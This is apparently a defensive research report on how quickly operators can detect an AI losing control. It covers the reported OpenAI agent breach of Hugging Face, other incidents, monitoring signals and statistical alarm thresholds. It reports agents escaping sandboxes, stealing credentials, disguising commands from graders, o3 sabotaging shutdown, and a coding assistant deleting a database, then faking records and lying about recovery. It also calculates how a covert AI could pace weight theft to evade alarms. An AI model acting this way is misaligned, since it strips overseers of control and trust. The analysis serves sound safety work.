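The best source on the agents' pace is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought, as well as messages from the agents' main board.

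OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments that began on 8 July. One of them set up the main message board that evening. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and exchanged over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, roughly nine a minute. The investigators counted about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

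The agents also organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group. Stopping a single agent would have achieved little, because its findings were already on the board.

Nobody could have followed all this as it happened. At ten seconds per message, one person would need about 24 eight-hour days to read the board's roughly 70,000 messages, and the investigators delegated much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. But the first few messages were enough to show that something was wrong, because a server that distributes software should not be carrying messages between agents that are meant to be isolated.

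The pace mattered more once the break-in had started. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access on several computer clusters in under 13 hours. A daily check could have missed the whole escalation.

METR and Redwood did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, and they did not see its technical report before publication. The dates of the alerts therefore come from OpenAI's own account, although the company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

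### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face did not know that the agents existed, yet it stopped them well before OpenAI found out. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face explains that it uses language models to separate security signals from daily noise. This system detected the intrusion by connecting several of the signals.

The IT firm noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises a longer report that Hugging Face released on 27 July. Several layers of the company's security produced signals during the attack, but the system did not combine them or raise their severity as it should have. The sensors therefore worked at Hugging Face too, and the delay came from sorting and judging what they had picked up.

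Hugging Face's disclosure does not give an exact detection time, but detection and response together took at most about 58 hours. The agents obtained the first credentials at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. This is close to the 64 hours Schwartau gives for a warning that goes unanswered over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

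The amount of activity varied a great deal over those days. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including the preparation outside Hugging Face's systems:

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a way to send commands |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading |
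| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials to reach more systems |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

The quietest full day was the one before the break-in, so an alarm triggered only by the volume of activity would have been least likely to go off when it could still have prevented the breach. The agents also sent their commands through ordinary public web services, so their traffic did not go to addresses with a bad reputation. They encoded much of what they took, and a simple search of the logs afterwards found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the rest could not be read without the key.

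Whether Hugging Face cut the connection in time depends on what it was protecting. The company acted too late to keep the agents away from credentials, some private code and five datasets with solutions to hacking tests. But it found no tampering with the models and software packages it offers to the public. Such tampering could have spread the damage to many other organisations.

### Other incidents

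The dates are much rougher for most other cases. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 incidents that developers, evaluators or public bodies documented between January 2025 and 26 September 2026. Most reports on incidents in evaluations omitted the detection date. The paper gives all three dates for only one case, in which an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

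In the table below, a dash means that the audit gives no detection date.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Disclosure | What is known about the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent reaches the Australian portal | 18 June | 11 August | 24 September | Nobody noticed for 54 days |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board | May | Weeks before disclosure, according to unnamed staff | 4 September, by outside researchers | Staff knew, but OpenAI did not tell the public |
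| Early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fails to abort a test | January | – | September | The command to abort did not work |
| Claude Opus 4.7 reaches a real system during a test | April | – | July | Misconfigured test with open internet access |
| Google's Gemini breaks into real systems during a test | May | – | August | Open internet access; the model stopped by itself |
| Agents in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests act outside their limits | July | – | August | A faulty prompt led the agents to believe there was no solution |
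| Meta's Muse Spark reaches a real system during a test | July | – | August | Misconfigured test with open internet access |

The Australian case took 54 days to detect and another 44 to disclose. Bouke does not say how it was discovered, but OpenAI was reviewing its past test runs after the Hugging Face breach and may have found it then. Bouke also cites an article in *The Record*, a cybersecurity news site, about growing doubts that the agent had hacked the portal at all.

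The wiki incident shows why a disclosure date is a poor substitute for a detection date. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. Anyone still maintaining the site could easily have seen the change. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had written about it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Treating the disclosure date as the detection date would overestimate detection time by at least those weeks.

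On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in its cybersecurity tests, at least one of which dated back to April. In one, a research model ended its attack after identifying the computer it had broken into as unrelated to its task. Gemini likewise stopped in all three of its intrusions once it identified the target as real. In these cases the harm ended without anyone having to notice, but only because the models stopped on their own, which a defence against misaligned AI cannot count on.

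The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task with a command, which failed because of a configuration error, and it tried to give up seven more times. Anyone watching for such attempts would have had eight chances to notice that something was wrong with the test. Bouke does not report whether anyone was watching.

In 19 of the 22 incidents, the agents had open access to the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. An always-on control, such as having no physical connection to the internet, might have prevented many of them. But OpenAI's package server was connected for a legitimate purpose, and operators may not recognise that kind of connection as a security gap until an agent uses it.

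### Missing incidents and agents that hide

These cases don't give a reliable average detection time. An audit can't include incidents that nobody has noticed, and an incident from August 2026 that took 54 days to discover would have come to light after Bouke's search ended. These omissions make detection look faster than it is. But companies have little reason to publish a case in which an alarm worked within minutes and nothing happened, which makes detection look slower. Nobody knows which effect is larger. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also points out that there is often very little public information about the published cases.

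All but one of Bouke's 22 incidents also come from tests or training. Developers sometimes switch off safeguards in tests to measure what a model can do, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym, so detection might be faster in a commercial product. It might also be slower, because a product has far more users and more legitimate traffic, which could hide an agent's actions.

A bigger uncertainty is how long it would take to notice an AI that was hiding from its operators. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to conceal things, but mainly from the software that graded their test. They wrongly believed the software would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers.

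They were still learning skills that would help an AI do so. METR and Redwood found that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command from the real one, though only on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each group examined.

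An AI that wanted to avoid a shutdown would have good reason to attract less attention than these agents did. It could scan the network slowly or not at all, and it would avoid overloading a server that its operators depend on. Such an AI might never have triggered the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

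## Choosing signals and setting the alarm threshold

How much an AI must limit its detectable activity to stay hidden depends on what its operators measure and how much evidence they require before an alarm goes off. Requiring more evidence reduces the false alarms that can cause operators to overlook a real one, but it also delays the real alarm.

### What operators can watch

| Signal | How soon it could show misbehaviour | What it misses | How the AI could influence it |
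|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Within seconds of a change in workload | What the chips are computing | Keep its workload steady |
| Network traffic | Within seconds of the start of a transfer | Data hidden in permitted traffic | Send less, or send it more slowly |
| Account and permission changes | As soon as the change reaches a log | Misuse of rights the AI already has | Use stolen credentials or delete the log |
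| Chip inventories | At the next count, days to months later | Misuse of chips that are still in place | Alter the records |
| The AI's actions | As each command runs | The purpose of steps that look harmless | Disguise commands or split up a task |
| Chain of thought | Possibly before the AI acts | Reasoning that the AI doesn't write down | Write something misleading |

An AI would find it hard to falsify the readings of a power meter that has no connection to the computers the AI runs on. But the meter shows only how much work the chips are doing, so it could help expose a secret training run but is less useful for detecting the copying of a model's weights, which uses very little electricity. Network traffic is a better signal of an escape, because the weights have to leave through the network unless a person carries them out. Encrypting the weights hides their contents but doesn't reduce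 the amount of data sent, which can still be monitored.

Changes to accounts and permissions are rarer than network connections and usually easier to interpret. OpenAI's agents, for example, created administrator accounts that nobody had authorised. An AI with administrator rights may be able to delete logs of its actions, so they have to go straight to a machine the AI cannot reach.

The AI's actions and its chain of thought reveal most about its intentions, but the AI produces both. If a model writes down a plan before carrying it out, an alarm at that stage uses none of the time budget, but there is no such warning if the model leaves the plan out of its written reasoning. Actions are harder to leave out because an AI has to act to cause harm, and the machine that runs a command can keep its own record in case the AI misdescribes it.

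### Which signs of lost control leave a trace

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose seven warning signs in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They adapt a method that intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. An indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it has occurred. Some of their indicators would be much easier to observe than others.

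| Indicator | Possible evidence | How an operator could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Odd requests to other software, unexpected connections, unusual permission requests | From logs, as it happens |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown, concealing errors | From logs if the AI changes a shutdown program; hidden errors need investigation |
| Model and behaviour drift | Unlogged changes to the model, gradually less truthful answers | By checking the model's files and repeating the same tests |
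| Scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) | Missing or inconsistent chain of thought, invented justifications | A simple check finds missing text; someone has to judge the rest |
| Deception | Different answers in tests and in real use | By comparing answers and knowing which are true |
| Manipulation | Behaviour adapted to a vulnerable person | By reading the conversations |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal in training) | Failure in unfamiliar situations | Only once such a situation arises |

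Unauthorised resource acquisition is the only indicator that shows up mostly in records operators can check automatically. It is also the most relevant to physical controls, because an AI trying to escape needs computers and network access elsewhere. Some self-preservation is also easy to observe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. A program that checks whether the shutdown file has changed could detect this sabotage, whatever the model's motive.

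Goal misgeneralisation may leave no sign to detect before an agent misbehaves. In one experiment, a game-playing agent behaved as researchers wanted and appeared to have learned to collect a coin. When they moved the coin to the middle of the level, the agent ignored it and carried on to the right-hand end.

The report also defines six warning levels, from 0 (no indications anywhere) to 5 (control mechanisms fundamentally compromised). Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several. These levels could help a government follow the industry over months, but they are too slow to trigger a power cut at one data centre. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by level 4, dangerous systems may already be in wide use and the time between detection and intervention may be too short for containment.

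### How evidence adds up to an alarm

A single odd reading rarely justifies an alarm, but a long run of slightly odd ones might. Bourazas, in *SPC slides 7*, explains that a test based only on the latest reading works for large, sudden shifts but wastes useful history when a shift is small and persistent. The statistician E. S. Page published a test for persistent shifts in 1954, originally for industrial inspection. His cumulative-sum test works as follows:

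1. Give each reading a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely that reading is if misbehaviour has begun than if everything is normal.
2. Add the score to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

While everything is normal, the average score is negative and the total stays near zero. Once misbehaviour begins, the total rises by an average of D per reading, where D measures how much information each reading carries about the change. Let γ be the average number of readings between false alarms. A threshold of ln(γ), the natural logarithm of γ, is high enough to keep false alarms at least that far apart on average. The total therefore takes about this many readings to reach the threshold:

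detection delay ≈ ln(γ) / D.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that when false alarms are rare, essentially no rule has a shorter worst-case average delay than Page's test. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, reports that George Moustakides later proved Page's test exactly optimal by this standard. Both results assume that the readings are independent and that their normal and abnormal patterns are known. Lorden also dealt with changes of unknown size, using a modified test that considers many possible sizes at once.

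If an operator takes one reading a minute and accepts one false alarm a year, γ is 525,600 and its natural logarithm is about 13.17. If D is 0.05, the delay is 13.17 / 0.05, or about 263 minutes (4.4 hours). For readings that follow a bell curve, a D of 0.05 means the average has risen by about a third of a standard deviation, which is too small to notice at a glance on a chart.

Accepting more false alarms saves little time. Allowing one a week instead of one a year cuts the delay only to 3.1 hours, and allowing one a decade raises it to 5.2 hours. Doubling D halves the delay, so a more informative signal usually helps more than a more sensitive threshold.

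When a signal is very informative, the delay can be very short. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's result to detecting when a language model starts making things up. It estimates D at about 3.5 per token, so the shortest possible average delay is about 1.3 tokens with one false alarm every 100 tokens, and about six tokens with one every billion.

### Faster readings and quieter behaviour

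Reading the same instrument more often doesn't necessarily shorten the delay, because a data centre's power draw in one second is usually close to its draw in the previous second. If the operator took a reading every second and each one carried 0.05 of new information, the delay would fall from 4.4 hours to under six minutes. But if 60 readings a minute contain only as much information as one did before, D falls to a sixtieth of its former value and the delay stays at about 4.4 hours.

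A more precise formula shows why. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study intruders who know how often the defenders accept a false alarm and make their behaviour look almost normal. For such faint changes, the threshold *h* and the delay are approximately given by

eʰ − *h* − 1 = γD and delay = (*h* − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / D.

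With one reading a minute and D at 0.05, the delay is 3.1 hours, somewhat less than Lorden's approximation gives. If the operator splits the same information into readings a second apart, γ becomes 60 times larger and D 60 times smaller, so their product, the threshold and the delay in hours all stay the same.

The next table shows what happens as misbehaviour becomes harder to distinguish from normal activity, with one reading a minute and one false alarm a year.

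| Information per reading (D) | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay by the formula for faint changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 0.005 | 1.8 days | 23 hours |
| 0.0005 | 18 days | 6.4 days |
| 0.00005 | 6 months | 34 days |
| Almost zero | No limit | About a year |

In Lorden's formula, the delay grows without limit as D approaches zero. In the other formula, the delay levels off at a year only because the test raises a false alarm about once a year anyway. When D is near zero, an alarm that happens to go off during the misbehaviour is no better than a false one, and staff who investigate it may well find nothing and reset it.

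Quiet behaviour also slows the AI down, because a thief who sends less data per minute needs longer to finish. Suppose that outgoing traffic at a site has a standard deviation of 100 megabytes a minute. A leak of 32 megabytes a minute then gives a D of 0.05, and about 8 gigabytes leave in the 4.4 hours before the alarm. A slower leak can take more in total. By the formula for faint changes, the thief gets the most data out by leaking about 0.45 megabytes a minute. The alarm then comes after 86 days on average, by which time about 56 gigabytes have left, still less than 3 percent of a two-terabyte model. Ramtin and colleagues find a similar pattern for a broad class of damage measures, where total damage is greatest at the boundary between detectable and covert behaviour.

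The amount a thief can take before the alarm grows in proportion to the normal variation in traffic. If the standard deviation is about 3.6 gigabytes a minute, a thief could, on average, take the whole two-terabyte model before the alarm. For a compressed copy a quarter of the size, a standard deviation of 0.9 gigabytes a minute would be enough. A cap of 10 megabits per second allows only 75 megabytes a minute in total, so traffic cannot vary that much. The cap therefore makes theft easier to detect as well as slower.

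These figures are optimistic for the defender in two ways. Real traffic rises and falls with the working day, so its readings aren't independent. And if the operators regularly update their estimate of normal traffic, an AI could increase its own traffic so gradually that the estimate comes to include the leak.

### When almost every alarm is false

If harmful sessions are extremely rare, a company that runs many AI sessions may also have to check many false alarms for each harmful session it catches. Suppose it runs a million sessions a day, one of which is harmful, and its detector flags 99 percent of harmful sessions and 0.1 percent of harmless ones. The detector will probably catch the harmful session, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. At ten minutes each, checking these would take about 167 staff hours, or a full working day for 21 people.

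Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. When attacks are rare, the usefulness of an alarm depends mainly on how often the detector flags innocent activity. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument around 2000 about detecting intruders in computer networks. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 percent would leave the 167 hours of work unchanged. If the company had one harmful session a year instead of one a day, its staff would check about 365,000 false alarms for each real one.

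The backlog adds directly to detection time. Four people working eight hours each can check 192 alarms a day. If they pick alarms at random, they have less than a one-in-five chance of checking the real one on the day it arrives, even if the detector raised it within a second.

A second, independent check with the same error rates would cut false alarms from about 1,000 a day to one, and the two together would still catch 98 percent of harmful sessions. The checks would have to use different information, such as network traffic and permission changes, so that one trick doesn't defeat both.

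Operators can also reserve intensive checks for cases that have already raised suspicion. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes a procedure that takes readings at a constant rate until a cumulative-sum test raises an alarm, then collects data as fast as possible until the alarm subsides or someone stops the process. In a data centre, a first alarm about traffic could start detailed recording of every connection, and only a second, stronger alarm would disconnect the network. The first threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

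### What a fixed rule can catch

Fast detection doesn't always require AI. A fuse melts when too much current flows through it, and a router can automatically enforce a traffic limit. Both act faster than a person could, and neither has goals that could be misaligned or judgement that another AI could manipulate. Page's test is also only arithmetic once people have decided what normal and abnormal readings look like.

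A tripwire can use any measurable condition, as long as normal work rarely meets it and the AI cannot change the sensor or the alarm rule.

| Signal | What a tripwire can check | What requires interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Whether use exceeds the approved level | Whether the chips are doing the approved work |
| Network traffic | Whether a destination is on the approved list, or the daily total exceeds a limit | Whether permitted traffic contains stolen data |
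| Account and permission changes | Whether anyone has created an administrator account | Whether the person whose account it is made a permitted change |
| Chip inventories | Whether a serial number is missing | Whether theft or a clerical error explains the gap |
| The AI's actions | Whether an unapproved program has opened the weights | Whether a series of permitted commands amounts to an attack |
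| Chain of thought | Whether the text is missing | Whether the text is honest |

The alert of 27 June 2026 needed both: a tool to detect the network scan and people to judge whether it was legitimate.

Operators can avoid some of these judgements by restricting what the AI may do. If agents may never create administrator accounts, any that they create is a reason to stop them, whatever its purpose. A package server could likewise refuse all uploads from agents, so that any attempt to leave a message there would trigger an alarm. The agents lose some flexibility, but the signal becomes much more informative because harmless sessions no longer produce it.

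An AI that knows a limit can avoid triggering the alarm by staying just below it, but the limit still slows the theft. If a site allows one gigabyte of outgoing data a day, an AI that never exceeds this needs 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to remove a two-terabyte model.

Fixed rules work least well against an AI that fakes what they check for. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite orders to change nothing. A simple rule could have blocked the deletion immediately. But the assistant then created more than 4,000 fake user records designed to pass the automatic validation checks, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the original data. To discover the fake records, someone had to doubt data that passed those checks.

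## Deciding when human-speed watching is enough

People can be the detectors for some of the dangers that physical controls address, mainly the slow ones. Human-speed watching is enough when four conditions hold together:

- The time budget is days or longer, so the evidence can wait until someone reads it, asks a colleague and goes to look.
- The AI cannot easily alter the signal.
- The alarms are few enough for people to read all of them.
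- People can undo the damage if they notice it late.

A long time budget helps little on its own. If an AI can edit the records that inspectors read, a year of inspections may find nothing. It also matters whether the damage can be undone, because watchers make mistakes. Inspectors who overlook a half-built chip factory in March can still close it in June, but nobody can undo the theft of an AI's weights.

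Operators can check whether there are too many alarms by measuring the uninvestigated rate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines this as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. Each site sets its own tolerance, which should be close to zero where a single missed alert could lead to a stolen model.

### Verdicts on five dangers

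| Danger | Days or longer? | Signal hard to alter? | Few alarms? | Can people undo the damage? | Are people enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of a chip factory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diversion of chips | Yes | If people count the chips | Yes | Until the chips have trained a dangerous model | Yes, with physical counts |
| Hidden cluster | For a large new site | Partly | Depends on how many buildings need checking | Until a copy of the model leaves | Fast enough for large sites, but they may not find them |
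| Theft of weights | Only behind a tight cap | If the meter is out of the AI's reach | On a quiet network | No | Only behind a tight cap |
| Attack already spreading | No | No | No | Partly | No |

Fab construction is the clearest case where human-speed watching is enough. An AI might falsify a permit or a stored satellite image, but it would also have to deceive the people who deliver the machines and those who live nearby. Analysts who doubt an image have time to send someone to the site.

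Whether human-speed watching is enough to catch chip diversion depends on how inspectors count the chips and how often. An AI with access to an inventory database could change the serial numbers, but it would need a human accomplice to fool an inspector who opens the racks. If a developer needs three months to turn diverted chips into a dangerous model and governments need one month to respond, inspectors have to visit at least every two months.

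People could judge in time whether a suspicious building hides a large cluster, but they may never find the building. Software could help them search satellite images, and they could check the results themselves. A small cluster running an escaped copy of an AI is even harder to find, and the copy could move elsewhere before anyone visits.

Weight theft over an ordinary connection is too fast for human monitors to catch in time. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) describes an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of entry, and an AI already running in the data centre doesn't need to break in. Human monitoring is enough if a tight cap on outgoing data gives staff days instead of hours to respond.

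People will usually notice an attack that is already spreading, because systems stop working. But by then it may have spread too far for local measures to contain it. Automatic rules therefore have to isolate the affected machines first, and people can then decide on wider measures.

### What nuclear plants leave to their operators

Nuclear engineers divide work between machines and people in much the same way. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that safety systems should start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes. The plant should then need no human intervention for about 30 minutes. The guide also cites the IAEA's advice on safety analysis, which suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

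A safety analysis "credits" an operator's action when it relies on that action to keep the plant safe. ONR's method for deciding whether to credit one works as follows:

1. Engineers calculate the latest moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state.
2. They estimate how long operators need to detect the fault, diagnose it and plan a response.
3. They assume that operators begin to act only after that time or after 30 minutes, whichever is longer.
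4. They add the time the action takes. The operators must finish before the latest moment from step 1.

ONR starts the 30 minutes when the control room receives an indication of the problem. The Western European regulators' association starts them when the fault occurs, so a slow instrument leaves operators less time to think. ONR's starting point suits AI better, because the records of an agent's actions may take hours to reach anyone.

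Under the rule, people can make the decision in a weight theft if the copying is slow enough. A two-terabyte model takes 4.4 hours to copy at one gigabit per second. If an automatic alarm goes off at the start, staff have time for their 30 minutes and another ten to cut the network. At ten gigabits per second, the copy takes about 27 minutes, so the cut would have to be automatic.

ONR's reason for the rule is that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without yet understanding what is happening. The half-hour figure is a design principle that makes engineers build automatic systems large enough to handle a fault alone. The guide states that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long people need, so it should not be read as a measured human reaction time.

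American engineers have a similar tradition. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes a 1984 standard that gave designers simple timing rules for choosing between operators and automatic protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed in a 1982 assessment, which appears in its *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, and that automatic controls fail once in 10,000. It used these figures in a cost-benefit estimate with very large uncertainties. The NRC eventually closed the issue without new requirements, because better training, clearer emergency procedures and plant-by-plant reviews had addressed the concern.

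As an exception to the 30 minutes, ONR accepts that a crane driver can react sooner, because the driver is already in control, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop. An engineer who supervises one AI agent, with orders to stop it if it contacts any outside address, is in a similar position. The on-call staff at OpenAI were in a different position, because they had to judge whether a network scan was part of a hacking test.

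Operators may also start a safety system before it starts automatically, but they should not be able to switch it off while it is working correctly and the plant still needs it. This rule may matter even more for AI, because an AI, unlike a reactor, can argue with its operators. If staff cannot cancel an automatic stop while its trigger condition persists, the AI cannot end the stop by persuading them that the alarm is false.

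Other parts of nuclear practice don't carry over to an opponent that adapts. A failure rate of one in 10,000 describes random breakdowns, but an AI could search for the one situation in which the automatic stop fails and then create it deliberately. It could also wait until a Sunday night to act, or set off other alarms to distract the people watching. Reactor designers know what a safe shutdown looks like, whereas an AI company that has switched off a model may still have to find out whether a copy is running elsewhere.

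### How well people watch

Watching for rare events is hard for people even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Mackworth's laboratory studies, published from 1948 onward, showed that people become less likely to detect brief signals the longer they watch, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*. The decline typically occurs within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. People are also slower to respond to rare signals than to frequent ones, and more likely to miss them. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* illustrates the danger of a slow response with the 1999 Paddington rail disaster in Britain, in which a train travelled 600 metres past a stop signal into the path of another.

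Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline, as Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) note in *Advances in vigilance research*. Some argue that much of it comes from a growing reluctance to report signals rather than a failure to see them, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Shorter shifts would help people who stop seeing signals, but people who hesitate to report them may instead need to know that nobody will blame them for a false alarm.

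This research is evidence against having a person watch an agent's commands on a live display. It applies much less to weekly reviews, because a missing chip will still be missing the next day, and a half-built fab will still be there, so someone else can look then.

People may also start to ignore alarms when there are too many. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports that devices in adult intensive care units generate about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and that more than 80 percent need no action. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93 percent of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

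*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) links burnout among computer security analysts to workload, weak support from managers and the volume of false alarms. But it also cites a study by Kokulu and colleagues in which practitioners did not see false alarms as a main problem. They pointed instead to managers who focused on metrics while analysts cared about usable tools and practical constraints. Cutting false alarms may therefore not be enough if analysts lack the tools or support to deal with the remaining alarms.

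### How long human intruders stay unnoticed

Recent figures on human intruders show how far detection can lag behind an attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. CrowdStrike, the security firm that advised OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, measures how fast criminals spread.

| Measure for 2025 | Source | Time |
|---|---|---|
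| Median dwell time (how long an intruder stays before detection) | Kutscher | 14 days |
| Median dwell time in espionage cases | Kutscher | 122 days |
| Dwell time with BRICKSTORM, a hidden program on network devices | Kutscher | Nearly 400 days |
| Average breakout time (from entry until the intruder moves to another system) | CrowdStrike | 29 minutes |
| Fastest breakout | CrowdStrike | 27 seconds |

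The median dwell time is about 700 times the average breakout time in CrowdStrike (2026). The ratio is rough, because the two firms investigate different cases and CrowdStrike's average covers only criminals. Both firms also sell security services, so they have a commercial reason to stress how fast attackers are. Their data also cannot include undiscovered intrusions.

These delays also come from teams that often had automated tools, so they do not measure how long people take without them. Victims found the first evidence themselves in only 52 percent of Mandiant's investigations. The espionage cases are probably the closer comparison for an AI that hides, since spies try to stay in a network rather than demand a ransom.

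A company that relies on people to notice an AI's misbehaviour over months has to keep its records at least that long. In the BRICKSTORM cases, intruders put a program on devices such as routers, which typically lack standard security monitoring, and it could stay there for more than a year. Standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days, so investigators could no longer see how the intruders had got in.

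Kutscher also advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. Criminals who break in often hand their access to a second group, and the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The advice makes sense for attacks that move this fast, but it gives tired analysts more alarms to treat as urgent. Automatically isolating the affected machine would avoid this conflict but would cause some unnecessary interruptions.

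### How a slow login exposed the XZ backdoor

People sometimes notice things that their tools miss. In March 2024 the software developer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor, or hidden way in, in XZ Utils, compression software included in many versions of the Linux operating system. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund explains that he had noticed remote logins using too much processing power. In his test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the extra half-second to the compression software, although he was "*not* a security researcher".

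Automated tools had detected some signs of the backdoor. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Valgrind, a program that checks how software uses memory, began to report errors in the backdoor's code on 4 March. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan and had become one of the project's maintainers, published a false fix four days later and then changed the backdoor to stop the errors. An AI company would repeat the mistake of letting the attacker explain the alarm if it asked an agent to investigate alarms about its own work.

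Freund found the backdoor 33 days after its first release. That was in time to prevent most of the damage, because few Linux versions had adopted it and most of those were test versions. But the margin was small, because Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had added the latest release to its development system the day before the discovery, and the attacker asked Ubuntu to do the same on the day Freund found it.

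The case supports human-speed watching only in part. Freund had weeks to investigate, a symptom the attacker had failed to hide, and the skill to follow it up. But nobody had assigned him to look, and a company cannot rely on a curious engineer happening to notice a half-second delay.

### How quickly governments can decide what they face

For dangers outside a company's own buildings, detection may not be complete until a government recognises the problem. An exercise that Smith and colleagues ran at RAND opened with 26 people dead in Los Angeles after an attack on vehicles, robots, water systems and power supplies. Participants wanted to deter China from further action, for example around Taiwan, if it was responsible, but wanted its help to lock down networks if the cause was a rogue AI. Doing both would have been very difficult.

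About a week later in the story, the participants learned that AI agents were responsible. The designers wrote this delay into the scenario, so it is not evidence of how long a real investigation would take. The exercise is better evidence of which decisions have to wait for an investigation. Participants identified several "no-regret" responses that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

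But participants doubted that the United States was prepared. They thought it had little ability to shut down selected systems, and they did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. The government would also have to rely on the owners of affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour. In every run, some participants argued that defending against such attacks would probably require AI.

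Governments may lose further time deciding whether an incident is an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for declaring one and no consensus on the best warning signs. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, saw this delay in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals misused a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also relied on the developer's account of the risks, and their government had publicly backed that developer.

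*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes that some events, including the theft of model weights and a developer's loss of control, should trigger escalation immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm. This would save the time officials spend on debate, though someone would still have to detect and report the theft. Some planning has begun in China, where a standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

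Governments could take a month to debate their response to a fab that takes years to build, but for stolen weights they would have to agree on the triggers and the response beforehand.

### An AI that behaves well until it can win

A patient AI could defeat all of this by doing its work honestly and passing its tests until it could act decisively, giving people nothing to notice before then.

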